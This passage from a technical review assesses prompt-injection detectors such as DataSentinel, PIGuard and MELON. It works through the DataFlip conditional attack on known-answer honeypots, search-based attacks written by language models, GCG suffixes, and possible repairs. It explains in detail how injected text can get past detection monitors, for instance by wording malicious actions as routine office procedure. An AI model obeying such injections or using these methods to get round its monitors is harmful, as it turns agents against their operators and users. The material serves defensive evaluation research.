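These figures add up to 180 of 601, or 30%. In the 2025 tests, DataSentinel had caught at least 93% of known attacks, by the more cautious of the paper's two figures. Nearly all the text detectors failed on the pop-ups, and *WAInjectBench* attributes this to extra text that obscures the instruction. DataSentinel's misses on the forum posts are harder to excuse, because PromptArmor caught 61% of those posts. The posts ask an agent to carry out actions on a website. A detection model without tools may be less likely to respond to such a request than to a request to label a sentence, though nobody has tested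 this explanation.

Fine-tuning did help. Plain known-answer detection with an instruction-trained Mistral-7B caught none of the 991 malicious texts. The model followed the decoy instruction so reliably that it returned the key after every one of them, and after all but three of 2,707 harmless texts. DataSentinel's fine-tuned model followed the instruction less reliably, raising about 29 false alarms on the same harmless texts but detecting 180 of the malicious ones.

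Detectors' performance commonly drops from one collection of texts to another. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, a classifier called PIGuard caught 95% of the injections in BIPIA and 2% of those in AgentDojo, both at an FPR of 1%. PIGuard's training data contained more than a thousand complete BIPIA inputs. Liu, the paper's author, concludes that a detector works on inputs whose form resembles its training data. DataSentinel was trained on news sentences followed by a separator, an instruction and more data. Six of its nine known attacks are templates, and the common ones share that layout.

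DataSentinel did better on false alarms. It flagged 1.1% of the harmless web texts, close to its rate in the original tests. It flagged 2.0% of the harmless comments and issue reports, but their pages contained an average of 6.7 such texts. If the errors were independent and one flagged comment blocked the whole page, about one harmless page in eight would not reach the agent.

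## Why the right answer does not prove the data is clean

The people who wrote the web injections that DataSentinel missed weren't thinking about honeypots. Choudhary and colleagues designed an injection, DataFlip, specifically for the honeypot test and presented it at the AISec workshop in 2025. DataFlip is a short, hand-written text that requires no gradients or search. On six of the seven injected tasks, the released DataSentinel model passed more than 87% of the contaminated inputs as clean. The researchers attribute this to the logic of the test, not to a gap in one model's training.

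In 2022, the software developer Simon Willison called using language models to guard other language models "fundamentally flawed". He imagined an attacker adding a line that tells the detector to report no injection. That line would not fool known-answer detection, which checks whether the model outputs a key and doesn't ask it whether the data is clean. A model that obeyed the line would report no injection but omit the key, so the defender would flag the document. DataFlip adapts the trick to a detector that expects a key.

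### What the test assumes about the detection model

The example that Choudhary and colleagues use is an application that summarises unread emails, one of which contains an injected prompt asking for a reply with a malicious link. They write $\mathcal{E}(s,p)$ for the output that results from correctly following instruction $s$ inside prompt $p$. With this notation they state two axioms about how the detection model $g$ should respond to contaminated data. Axiom 1 is that it ignores the decoy instruction and so doesn't return the key:

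$$g(s_d(k)||x_c)\;\neq\;\mathcal{E}\big(s_d(k),\,s_d(k)||x_c\big)=k$$

Axiom 2 is that it follows the injected instruction instead:

$$g(s_d(k)||x_c)\;=\;\mathcal{E}\big(s_e,\,s_d(k)||x_c\big)=y_e$$

The defender only checks whether the key is missing, so Axiom 1 alone would be enough for detection. Axiom 2 explains why the key should be missing, since writing a reply with a link in it doesn't require the model to print DGDSGNH as well.

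Both axioms can hold only if the two instructions lead to different outputs. In the email example they do, since a malicious link is not the random string. But the attacker writes the injected instruction and can choose one that prints the key when followed correctly. Then $\mathcal{E}(s_e,\,s_d(k)||x_c)=k$, and the axioms contradict each other, because a model that follows the injection, as Axiom 2 requires, returns the key, which Axiom 1 rules out.

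### Two routes to a missed injection

The detection model can therefore return the key after contaminated data for two reasons. It may obey the decoy despite the injection, with probability $\epsilon_1$. This is an ordinary classification error, which Choudhary and colleagues call a Type I failure. Or it may obey the injection, with probability $\epsilon_2$, and the injection itself yields the key, which they call a Type II failure. Adding the two gives the false negative rate:

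$$\text{FNR}=\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2\cdot\mathbb{I}\big[\mathcal{E}(s_e,\,s_d(k)||x_c)=k\big]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if following the injection produces the key and 0 if it doesn't. An injection that asks for a malicious link has $\mathbb{I}=0$, so the FNR is $\epsilon_1$. An attacker who knows about the test can write an injection that produces the key, which makes $\mathbb{I}=1$ and the FNR $\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2$.

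The two probabilities needn't add up to 1, because a model can also do neither task and output a refusal, a comment or nonsense. The table compares three imaginary detection models, using invented probabilities.

| The model usually follows | $\epsilon_1$ | $\epsilon_2$ | Neither | FNR, ordinary injection | FNR, injection that yields the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The decoy | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
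| The injection | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.91 |
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The model that usually follows injections looks excellent in a test with ordinary attacks, where it misses 10 contaminated emails in 1,000, but it misses 910 in 1,000 when the attacker asks for the key. The model that usually follows the decoy misses 600 in 1,000 under ordinary attacks and about as many as the first model when the attacker asks for the key.

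The last column is always 1 minus the "neither" column. Training that lowers $\epsilon_1$ therefore gives no protection against this attack if the probability moves to $\epsilon_2$. The training has to move it to outputs that satisfy neither instruction, and only for contaminated data. The model that usually follows neither instruction has the lowest miss rate in the last column, but it would probably also fail to output the key for most clean documents.

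The formula simplifies by treating $\epsilon_2$ as a fixed property of the model. A model may follow one injection and ignore another, so a value measured with one wording may not hold for a different one.

### A secret that the injected text can refer to

The argument for the key rests on the claims that an attacker can't guess a random seven-letter string and that the string appears in the output only when the model has followed the decoy. Choudhary and colleagues accept the first claim but reject the second.

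The attacker writes the document before the defender draws the key, so the attacker never sees the key. When the detection model runs, however, the key and the attacker's text are in the same prompt. The text can refer to the key without containing it, just as the instruction "copy the title of this page" works on pages its writer has never seen. Using a longer key or drawing a new one for every document doesn't help, because the reference always points to the current key.

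In the notation above, the prompt is an input to $\mathcal{E}$. The output of an injected instruction depends on what surrounds it, so one injection can have different correct outputs in different prompts. DataFlip uses this by attaching a condition. If the text before it is the honeypot's instruction, the model should return the key and stop; otherwise it should carry out the injected task. The detection model receives the decoy, so the condition holds. The protected model $f$ receives the target instruction, so it doesn't. A successful attack gives

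$$g(s_d(k)||x_c)=k\qquad\text{and}\qquad f(s_t||x_c)=y_e$$

A conditional instruction removes the conflict between evading the detector and redirecting the protected model. The attacker now wants both models to abandon their operators' instructions, so a more forceful injection helps with both goals.

The conditional attack also needs much less access than the optimised attack by Liu and colleagues, which mostly failed even with the parameters of both models. Choudhary and colleagues assume an attacker who can send inputs to both models and read the replies, and who knows the wording of the decoy instruction but not the key. The conditional attack did far better because its designers considered what the test measures.

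As Willison pointed out, a general-purpose model asked whether a text contains an injection can also obey that text. Choudhary and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they describe $\epsilon_2$ as an error unique to known-answer detection and conclude that such detectors are easier to evade than ordinary classifiers. The problem is harder to fix in a honeypot, though. A defender can train a classifier to ignore every instruction in the document and lose nothing, but a honeypot works only if the model reacts to those instructions, since the missing key is the only signal.

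### Extracting the key from the released model

A returned key doesn't show why the model returned it, because obeying the decoy and obeying the injection now produce the same output. To tell them apart, Choudhary and colleagues changed the injection to ask for the key followed by the word "extracted". They tested it on the detection model that DataSentinel's developers had released, using 500 decoy instructions, each with a different random key. A model that followed only the decoy would not be expected to add that word.

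The output contained both the key and the word in 94.8% of cases. Other signature words, such as "coconut", made no significant difference.

This is the best available evidence on whether DataSentinel's detection model follows injections or recognises them. A model that recognised injections should have withheld the key, but the released model usually carried out the instruction in full. The experiment can't show that fine-tuning caused this, because there is no matching extraction rate for the model before fine-tuning.

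The injection in this experiment was also simpler than the full attack. It contained only a request for the key and the signature word, with no alternative task for the protected model.

### Detection rates by injected task

Choudhary and colleagues tested the full attack on the seven tasks from the DataSentinel evaluation, with 100 samples each. They paired each injected task with the six other target tasks, which gave 600 tests per injected task. This left out pairs of a task with itself, where an attack could succeed without an instruction.

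The table covers four protected models from the first half of 2025. For each model, it gives the share of inputs that DataSentinel flagged and the attack success value (ASV), which counts flagged inputs as failed attacks. All values are percentages, and the last two rows are averages of the published figures.

| Injected task | Flagged | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Llama 4 Scout | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
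| Duplicate sentences | 11.8 | 51.5 | 58.2 | 38.3 | 51.2 |
| Grammar correction | 2.5 | 42.2 | 50.3 | 24.0 | 14.3 |
| Hate detection | 1.3 | 45.0 | 64.5 | 48.8 | 64.0 |
| Language inference | 12.7 | 72.8 | 74.2 | 53.0 | 62.7 |
| Sentiment analysis | 6.3 | 59.8 | 88.8 | 52.7 | 71.3 |
| Spam detection | 5.0 | 59.3 | 84.3 | 50.3 | 70.7 |
| Summarisation | 53.5 | 11.5 | 14.4 | 8.9 | 10.4 |
| Average | 13.3 | 48.9 | 62.1 | 39.4 | 49.2 |
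| Average with no detector | – | 54.3 | 69.3 | 44.7 | 55.1 |

These results come from the version of the paper whose abstract reports a lowest detection rate of 1.5% and a highest attack success rate of 88%. A revised abstract reports 0% and 91%, which are slightly better results for the attack.

On average, DataSentinel reduced DataFlip's success by only 10% to 12%, depending on the protected model, so a returned key was almost no evidence that the data was clean. Suppose one document in 1,000 contains a DataFlip injection and the rest are clean. At the average miss rate, a returned key lowers the chance that a document is contaminated from 0.100% to 0.087%. The same detector caught every input in a test with the combined template, so against that attack a returned key would have been strong evidence of clean data.

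Summarisation is the exception, where DataSentinel caught 53.5% of the attacks. That is far above chance, although Choudhary and colleagues dismiss it as hardly better than random chance. The chance level depends on the false alarm rate, and DataSentinel flagged only one of their 700 clean inputs. A detector that flagged documents at random that rarely would also catch about one attack in 700. A detection rate of 53.5% is still of limited use against someone who can send the injection twice.

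The exception also shows that the model doesn't execute the condition reliably. If it did, the injected task wouldn't affect the detection rate, because the detection model should skip the text containing that task. Something in the summarisation inputs interfered. DataSentinel's training used news sentences and summarisation, so familiar material may have led the model to start the injected task or omit the key. The published rates don't distinguish between these two cases.

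The figures are less precise than they look. The attack text contains no target data, and the detection model never receives the target instruction, so changing the target task shouldn't change what the detection model reads. The 600 tests per injected task may therefore amount to about 100 different texts, each tested six times. Some answers must have varied between repeats, because the 1.3% for hate detection is 8 of the 600 inputs, which is not a multiple of six. With 100 distinct texts, the true rate for hate detection could easily be a few points higher, but the detector would still perform poorly.

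### How often the protected models obeyed

The 88% success rate in the abstract is for the best of 28 combinations, sentiment analysis on Claude 4 Sonnet, and the median is 52%. Much of the shortfall is unrelated to the detector. With no detector, the attack's ASV for sentiment analysis was 93.8% on Claude 4 Sonnet but 64.2% on GPT-4.1 and 57.3% on Llama 4 Scout, although all three models labeled at least 96% of the examples correctly when asked directly. On GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout, the injection apparently often failed to displace the target task.

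For grammar correction the pattern was reversed on three of the four models, which scored higher under attack than when the researchers gave them the task openly. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 28.5% when given the task openly and 51.7% under attack. Choudhary and colleagues think the wording of their attack makes models follow instructions more closely. A likely reason for the higher scores is that the attack demands only the answer, while models asked normally add explanations. These lower a score that compares the reply with a reference sentence. So the score on an open request, which the researchers describe as a loose upper limit on any attack, isn't always an upper limit.

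The test conditions also favoured the attacker. Choudhary and colleagues removed all harmless content from the contaminated data, which they say makes the attack stronger but easier to notice. In their own example, the application would pass the model several unread emails, one of them malicious, but the experiments correspond to an inbox containing only the attack. An attacker who controls a complete web page can create that situation, but one who controls a single review or forum post can't.

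They suggest strengthening the attack with optimised text of the kind used in NeuralExec and Universal, chosen so that the detection model takes one branch and the protected model takes the other. Judging by the figures, the protected model's branch seems the place to start, since the detection model already does what the attacker wants in most cases.

Newer protected models could shift the ASV in either direction. Developers train them to resist injected instructions, but models that follow instructions more precisely should also be better at following conditional ones. The detection rates don't depend on the protected model, because they come from a fixed model that anyone can download.

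### Did fine-tuning make the detector worse?

Choudhary and colleagues make a second claim, that DataSentinel's fine-tuning brings almost no benefit against existing attacks and does serious harm against theirs. They compared the released detector with untrained Mistral-7B. Averaged over the seven tasks, these are the shares of inputs after which each model returned the key:

| Inputs | Untrained Mistral-7B | DataSentinel |
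|---|---|---|
| Clean | 12.0% | 99.9% |
| Combined attack | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| DataFlip | 8.1% | 86.7% |

The miss rate fell by about two points on the combined attack but rose by 40 to 93 points on DataFlip, depending on the injected task. The claim would be right if these were the only results.

The row for clean inputs shows that the untrained model hardly ever returned the key, whatever it received. A detector that flagged 88% of documents at random would miss about 12% of attacks of any kind, so a miss rate of 8% on DataFlip reflects very little skill. The untrained model behaves like the one in the earlier example that follows neither instruction.

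It is fairer to compare the models by how well they separate contaminated text from clean text. Untrained Mistral-7B returned the key 4 percentage points more often after clean text than after DataFlip. For DataSentinel the gap was 13 points, about half of it due to summarisation, so both models did poorly. With the combined attack, the gap was 10 points for Mistral-7B and 100 for DataSentinel, so fine-tuning greatly improved separation against that attack.

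The baseline is part of the problem. Choudhary and colleagues link to the original Mistral-7B, which was not trained to follow instructions. That probably explains why it raised so many more false alarms than the untrained model in the DataSentinel paper.

An instruction-trained model would be the right baseline, because a defender who skipped fine-tuning would use one. It would probably do badly against DataFlip too. The instruction-trained Mistral-7B in *WAInjectBench* returned the key for every malicious text, so it seems to follow the decoy instruction almost regardless of what comes after it. A DataFlip injection also tells the model to return the key, so the model would have to disobey both instructions to leave it out. If this is right, fine-tuning helps the detector catch injections that don't request the key, most of which it had missed by following the decoy, but changes little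 against DataFlip, because the fine-tuned detector follows the injection and returns the key. Running DataFlip on an instruction-trained Mistral-7B would be an easy way to test this prediction.

Choudhary and colleagues give a better argument for the claim of harm. They point to a tension in the training, where the model should follow injected instructions but should not reveal the key if one of them tells it to. DataSentinel's objective would have penalised a DataFlip input like any other, but the simulated attacker never produced one. The easiest way for the model to leave out the key was therefore to obey any injected instruction, and the extraction experiment suggests that it learned to do this.

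Choudhary and colleagues accept that training a detector on examples of their attack, DataFlip, could teach it to resist those examples. They doubt it would resist other versions, because an attacker can ask for the key in a practically unlimited number of ways. Unseen wording is a problem for every trained detector, and none of their three experiments retrains a detector on DataFlip, so their doubt is untested. Logic does rule out the two extremes, since a model that always obeys the decoy misses every injection, and one that always obeys the injection misses every injection that asks for the key. A usable honeypot needs a model that obeys most injected instructions but refuses requests for the key, however the attacker phrases them. Such a model is already classifying instructions by what they ask for, so the defender might as well read that classification directly.

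### One conditional attack that failed and one that worked

One of the hand-written adaptive attacks that Liu and colleagues tested in the DataSentinel paper uses a conditional instruction with the same if-and-else structure, and the detector's false negative rate against it was 0.00. Choudhary and colleagues describe their own template as similar to that attack, but the detector's false negative rate against their template was between 0.87 and 0.99 for six of the seven injected tasks.

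A faulty copy of the detector is unlikely to explain the difference. Choudhary and colleagues used the released model, and Liu and colleagues may have tested another one. But in Choudhary and colleagues' other tests, the released model caught every combined attack and raised one false alarm on 700 clean inputs, which closely matches the published performance. Any fault in the release would have to affect only the response to DataFlip.

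Wording is a more plausible cause. DataFlip is worded as the main task, and it tells the detection model to print only the key and then stop. Both details matter because the test searches the output for a string. A model given two competing instructions might start the injected task and never print the key, and telling it to stop early makes that less likely.

The missing target data may matter even more. In DataSentinel's training, the injection always came after a clean news sentence, so the model could learn to react to the point where the article ends and an instruction begins. A DataFlip input has no such transition, because the attacker's instruction comes straight after the decoy. The injection can also refer to the decoy easily, since it is the text just before it. With an article in between, the reference is less direct, and the decoy includes an instruction to ignore everything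 that follows.

Running both templates on the released model, with and without harmless text in front, would distinguish between these two explanations. If DataFlip fails when it follows a news article, the published detection rates apply mainly to attackers who control the whole input, and operators could recover some protection by always placing known clean text before the document. If DataFlip still works, the wording is responsible.

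Whichever explanation is correct, the miss rate of 0.00 in DataSentinel applies to only one template. DataFlip kept the idea but changed the text, and the miss rate rose above 90% on four of the seven injected tasks. DataFlip is also a single template, but one successful template is enough to show that a detector is vulnerable to conditional attacks, which one failed template can't rule out.

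## Independent tests with search-based attacks

Choudhary and colleagues wrote DataFlip by hand after working out the logic of the honeypot test, but an attacker may not need to understand that logic. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues had a language model write injections against DataSentinel, check how each one scored and try again. They report that it got past the detector in every case.

### Attacks written by a language model

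In each round of a search-based attack, a language model proposes injections, the attacker tries them on the defended application and scores the results, and the model builds on the best attempts in the next round.

Nasr and colleagues used two versions of the search attack, evolutionary search and reinforcement learning. In evolutionary search, the attacking model's parameters stay fixed. A program stores past attempts, groups them by length and variety, and keeps the best in each group so that the search continues to explore different ideas. The attacking model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then reads a selection of these attempts and writes a new one. A second model scores the application's replies from 1 to 10, because simply marking attempts as failed would not show which ones came close. In reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, the scores are also used to update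 the attacking model's parameters, so it gets better at writing injections. They tested DataSentinel with reinforcement learning and the other detectors with evolutionary search.

GCG needs a model's gradients and swaps single tokens, so it would have to go through many intermediate texts to turn a blunt order into a polite administrative note, and most of them would probably score worse than the original. A language model can write the note in one step and check the application's last reply for hints about what went wrong. It produces ordinary prose without the odd tokens that GCG tends to produce. DataSentinel trained its detection model on such tokens, but probably not on prose that presents the attacker's task as part of the user's.

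### Sentiment analysis and spam detection

The test used two of the seven tasks from the DataSentinel evaluation, sentiment analysis and spam detection. The application asked the protected model to do one, and the attacker put text in front of the data to make the model do the other.

For each sample, the attacking model had 32 sessions of five attempts, or 160 attempts in all. It saw the output and the score after each one. It had also received the method section of the DataSentinel paper, and it had no safety training that might have made it refuse. The score was

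$$\text{score} = \text{PPL}_f(y_e) + 1.5\cdot\text{PPL}_g(k)$$

Here PPL is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. It is 1 when the model assigns the text a probability of 1, and it rises as the text becomes less likely. The first term is the protected model's perplexity on the attacker's output, and the second is the detection model's perplexity on the secret key. Lower scores are better for the attacker. Suppose one injection makes the attacker's output very likely but the key unlikely, with perplexities of 1.2 and 10. Its score is 16.2. Another injection makes the attacker's output less likely but keeps the key likely, with perplexities of 2 and 1.1, so it gets a better score of 3.65.

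Computing this score requires the key and probabilities from both models. An outsider using a chat window can't see those probabilities, but GCG needs even more access. An attacker practising on a copy of the detector could make up surrogate keys, as Liu and colleagues did.

The attack reached more than 80% accuracy on both injected tasks, which Nasr and colleagues describe as comparable to an undefended model. If the detector passed every input, the ASV was also above 0.8. A model that always gave the more common of two labels would be right at least half the time, so this accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. The attacker also had many attempts at each sample, so the figure doesn't measure the chance that a single document works. Nasr and colleagues give no false negative or false positive rate for this test.

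The attack's progress over time may matter more than its final accuracy. At first the attacking model wrote simple injections that failed immediately. Midway through training it found a few that partly worked, and then it improved quickly. Against other defences, the attack's score rose more smoothly. A tester with a smaller budget could have stopped before the attack on DataSentinel began to improve and wrongly reported that the defence was robust.

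Nasr and colleagues attribute the result to the attack redefining the task instead of overriding it. In their published example, the text presents spam detection as the main job and sentiment as a clue to the answer. That explains why the protected model follows the injected text, but not directly why the detection model returns the key. The example never mentions a key, so the detection model may have followed the decoy simply because nothing in the text seemed to compete with it. In Choudhary and colleagues' terms, this would be a Type I failure, whereas DataFlip causes Type II failures with an instruction to return the key. However, Nasr and colleagues also say that the final text exploited specific details of the mechanism, which sounds closer to DataFlip. Checking whether the successful texts refer to the decoy would show which explanation is right.

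The choice of tasks probably helped the attacker. Both tasks ask for a one-word label for a short text, so one can pass as a variant of the other. It would be harder to present "forward these emails" as a kind of sentiment analysis. *PIArena*, a platform for comparing defences (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), also identifies injected tasks that align with the target task as a fundamental difficulty. It may also have helped that the text came straight after the decoy instruction, as in the DataFlip tests.

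### GCG with a different target

Fluent prose is not the only way past DataSentinel. Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026), in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, used GCG to optimise a suffix of 20 tokens with full access to the detection model but no knowledge of the key. They added it to 600 injected prompts for each of six tasks. DataSentinel had caught all the prompts without the suffix, but with it the detector passed 96.5% as clean, and at least 90% on every task. (The text of the paper gives the failure rate as 100%, but the detailed results support the lower figure.)

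In the DataSentinel paper, an optimised attack with similar access got at most 6% of inputs past the detector in all but one case. The gap between that result and Datta and colleagues' suggests that the earlier attack, which ran for 50 steps, was too weak to show much about the detector's limits. But the earlier attack also had to make the injection work on the protected model, whereas Datta and colleagues counted an attack as successful once it passed the detector. Their suffix may have weakened some of the injections. They were also promoting a rival defence, although that doesn't make their measurement wrong.

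### Other detectors under the same search

Nasr and colleagues ran evolutionary search against four classifiers on the agent benchmark AgentDojo: Prompt Guard, PIGuard, a classifier from Protect AI, and Model Armor, a proprietary Google product. The attacker saw each detector's verdict and confidence score and could make up to 800 queries per scenario. The researchers also attacked MELON, which runs the agent a second time with a dummy request to summarise what its tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, MELON treats the tool output as containing an injection.

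These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the protected model:

| Defence | User tasks completed | Success of a fixed template | Success of search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Prompt Guard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |

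The medians leave out scenarios in which the search never succeeded, so they understate the effort needed to get past the detectors, especially PIGuard. Even so, most detectors delayed the attacker by a few dozen queries at most. PIGuard offered the most protection, but the agent completed barely half as many user tasks with it as without it. Prompt Guard hardly interfered with user tasks but stopped almost no attacks.

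PIGuard and MELON would both have looked perfect if tested only with template attacks. Search-based attacks showed that they performed differently and that neither was close to perfect.

Detectors therefore share a weakness against adaptive text, although they fail for different reasons. Many of the texts that got past the classifiers described the malicious action as a routine procedure, such as a log entry that office policy requires. A classifier has trouble flagging such text without also flagging real office notes. MELON, like DataSentinel, relies on a secret and has a similar flaw. When MELON protected Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defence. When the attacking model had full information about MELON, it quickly found a conditional injection that behaves harmlessly when the task is to summarise, and the success rate rose to 95%. DataFlip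 uses the same idea against a honeypot.

Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing the percentages across defences, because the benchmarks and attacks differ. DataSentinel's figure of more than 80% comes from labelling short texts, and PIGuard's 71% comes from making an agent use its tools, so they don't show which detector is stronger.

They still consider detectors "useful—but limited", because they are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated attacks. DataSentinel's results against ordinary injections fit that view. When Datta and colleagues tested it on four kinds of task from BIPIA, the attack success rate roughly halved in each, falling from 32.5% to 17.0% for emails and from 83.0% to 46.0% for code.

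In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model that could see only the application's replies, and tested it on DataSentinel and six other defences. None of the seven both withstood the attack and preserved performance on clean data. The defences that held up best did so by blocking harmless text along with malicious text. *PISmith* and DataSentinel share an author, so these results don't come only from rival researchers.

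### When evasion weakens the attack

Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, measured how often detectors miss injections and how often a protected model follows them. He had a language model write four paraphrases of each of 91 injections, keeping the instruction but making it read like ordinary document text. For each injection, he kept the paraphrase that got the lowest attack score from the detector. He then gave these paraphrases to Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to see whether it followed them.

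| Against Prompt Guard 2 | Original injections | Rewritten injections |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by the detector (FNR) | 0.593 | 0.989 |
| Followed by the protected model | 0.385 | 0.154 |
| Missed and followed | about 0.23 | 0.154 |

The 0.23 figure is the product of the two rates above it. Multiplying them is reasonable because, on a larger set of injections, Biswas found that the protected model followed missed injections about as often as caught ones. Measured directly on that set, the figure was also 0.23.

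Rewriting the injections raised the FNR by two-thirds, but the share that both reached the protected model and worked fell by about a third. That decline is uncertain, since with 91 injections the 95% interval for the rewritten texts runs from 0.088 to 0.231, but the results don't show an increase to match the one in the FNR. The instruction that alerts the detector also influences the protected model, so softening it weakens both effects.

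An attack can evade a detector and still work. Biswas selected paraphrases only by the detector's score and didn't check whether they still worked until the end, so he calls his combined rate a lower bound. The attack on DataSentinel scored its texts on both goals at every step, which is probably why they passed the detector and also redirected the model. An attacker could also try the original and the paraphrase and keep whichever works.

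The average also hides large differences between injected tasks. Instructions to replace words with emoji always worked in their original form. After they were rewritten to evade the Protect AI detector, 69% both passed it and worked, though there were only 13 such injections. No rewritten misinformation injection did both. Biswas calls the emoji category the most dangerous because of its success rate, but a leaked password could do far more harm than a reply full of emoji. ASV counts them equally, so the tester has to choose injected tasks that represent the harm the application could cause.

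Human attackers can run into the same trade-off. *CommandSans* is a defence that removes instructions addressed to an AI from the text an agent reads. *CommandSans* (2025) reports one success among 360 submissions by expert attackers for an injection that contained no explicit instruction.

### How strong an attacker to assume

These tests may reveal little about the attacks an ordinary company will receive, because real attackers rarely have the advantages the tests give them. Someone who sends a malicious email doesn't see the detector's confidence score or the probability of the secret key, and usually doesn't learn whether the email worked. They also can't make 160 attempts on one message without setting off many alarms.

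The objection is strongest when the attacker has to practise on the live system, where even a detector that delays the attack by 30 queries can help if someone reads the alarms. It is much weaker when the attacker can practise elsewhere. DataSentinel's detection model and Prompt Guard are free to download, and an attacker can buy access to the same commercial model that the application uses. The defender then sees none of the failed attempts, only the text that worked. Datta and colleagues similarly argue that strong attackers are realistic because detectors often stay unchanged, accept repeated queries and are accessible from outside.

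The attacker also has to find a working text only once. They can reuse or sell it, so one search may be enough for thousands of documents. The text may not transfer, though, because it may depend on the target task.

Nasr and colleagues say they wanted to know whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. Their result is a good reason not to give an agent access to a bank account just because it has a detector. It isn't an estimate of how many injections the detector will miss next month, which depends on who attacks and how much effort they make. An operator choosing between two spam filters might reasonably care more about such an estimate.

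Worst-case testing is also limited in practice because no test can include every attacker. On 29 AgentDojo scenarios, evolutionary search succeeded in 69%, while participants in a competition with $20,000 in prizes collectively broke all 29. The comparison favours the people, since hundreds took part and the search had one run per scenario, but it shows that defences that survived the automated attack were not secure.

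### What an adaptive test should report

The published tests of DataSentinel are difficult to combine because each leaves out something different. Nasr and colleagues report accuracy on the injected task without an FPR, and Datta and colleagues report how many injections passed the detector but not how many then worked. A fair test needs to give at least the following:

- **Access.** The report should state what the attacker sees of each model separately, and whether they know the decoy template and the key. "Black-box" is too vague for a system with two models.
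- **Queries.** The number of attempts matters, and so does the way the test counts success. Against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to resist injection, Yin and colleagues found that an earlier reinforcement learning attack succeeded 48% of the time with one attempt and 70% when any of ten could count. The report should therefore plot success against queries.
- **FPR.** The tester should measure false alarms at the same threshold as misses and on similar documents. Biswas first set Prompt Guard 2's threshold on short prompts. It then missed 69% of the injections meant to override a task inside a document, but flagged 14.5% of the clean documents. With the threshold reset to flag only 1% of those documents, it missed 96%.
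- **FNR.** Without it, nobody can tell whether a low ASV is due to the detector or to the protected model.
- **ASV.** The report should give its value with the detector switched on and with it switched off. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) goes a step further and scores detectors separately on attacks that worked and attacks that failed. Of its 2,000 attacks on each protected model, 800 worked on one and 569 on the other.

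The most urgent gap in the evidence on DataSentinel is its FPR. It was tiny on the short texts of the original evaluation, but Datta and colleagues found signs of a higher rate on AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions with accompanying text. With no attack present, the application completed only 22% of its tasks properly behind DataSentinel, compared with more than 90% behind eight of the nine other defences. DataSentinel was probably blocking clean inputs. However, the application's answers scored highly on another measure in the same test, so the evidence is mixed.

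The choice of attack can change the result as much as the choice of defence. Three search methods that Yin and colleagues ran against Meta-SecAlign-8B had average success rates of 11%, 16% and 21%, while their own attack reached 87%. Nasr and colleagues reached 96% with evolutionary search against a larger version of the same defence, on different tasks. A tester who had used only the weakest of these methods would have recommended the model. *PIPETTE* (2026) suggests that attackers trained with reinforcement learning may apply the same few strategies to more and more tasks, so that a model trained against them remains vulnerable to other strategies.

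Researchers also need to read the successful attacks, because some score well through tricks. In an experiment with StruQ, Nasr and colleagues' attacking model earned high scores by repeating the target phrase many times. This made the protected model likely to echo the phrase but revealed little about the defence. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand for such tricks.

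## Repairs, and secrets kept outside the prompt

DataFlip gets past the honeypot because the injected text can refer to the key without containing it. Choudhary and colleagues argue against three repairs that would keep the honeypot test, but they ran no experiments on them. Other researchers have stopped relying on a returned key and look for injections in other ways.

### Retraining the detection model and hiding the decoy

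The most direct repair is to add conditional injections to the contaminated training data. DataSentinel's objective could stay the same, since it already penalises the model for returning the key after contaminated data. But the simulated attacker can edit only the separator, so it would have to be extended to write conditional instructions.

Retraining would probably lower the miss rate on DataFlip's own template, but Choudhary and colleagues doubt that it would cover the many other ways to ask for the key. Training the model to refuse such requests also would not help against injections that never ask for the key. For example, an injection could tell the model to disregard the document whenever its task is to repeat a string. A model that obeys will carry out the decoy instruction and return the key.

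An easier repair is to hide the decoy template. DataFlip quotes it, so a defender could keep the wording secret or change it for each document. Choudhary and colleagues reply that the attacker doesn't need the exact words. The decoy's answer is fixed in advance, while the answer to the target instruction depends on the document, and an injection can use that difference as its condition. The attacker could also base the condition on the target task, which is often easy to guess. An email assistant, for example, probably summarises messages or drafts replies.

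Their experiments use only the published template, so they don't show how much a secret one would hinder an attacker. The closest evidence is from Nasr and colleagues, whose attacks on MELON succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defence and 95% with full information. If honeypots are similar, a secret template would stop some attacks but not most. Varying the template would also require the defender to retrain DataSentinel's detection model, which was trained on a single decoy instruction, and to measure false alarms again.

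### Testing a document slice by slice

A defender could also run the honeypot test on parts of a document and flag the whole document if any part makes the model omit the key from its output. This would probably work against the published version of DataFlip, because the second branch of its template contains an ordinary injected instruction. A part that starts at that branch leaves out the condition, and DataSentinel is good at catching ordinary injected instructions.

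Choudhary and colleagues object that an attacker who expects slicing can avoid including an ordinary injection, for instance by putting the condition and the task in the same sentence. They also consider it infeasible to test every slice of a long document. A document with $n$ sentences has $n(n+1)/2$ runs of consecutive sentences, so a 50-sentence document has 1,275 slices. At the 1.6 seconds per query that Liu and colleagues measured, testing them one after another would take 34 minutes.

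Slicing also increases false alarms. Suppose each slice of a clean document has a 1 in 700 chance of triggering an alarm, the rate in DataSentinel's original tests. If the errors were independent, 84% of clean 50-sentence documents would trigger at least one. Overlapping slices tend to share errors, so the real figure would be lower. Testing each sentence once, by itself, would take 80 seconds and reduce the 84% to 7%, but an attacker could then spread the instruction over several sentences.

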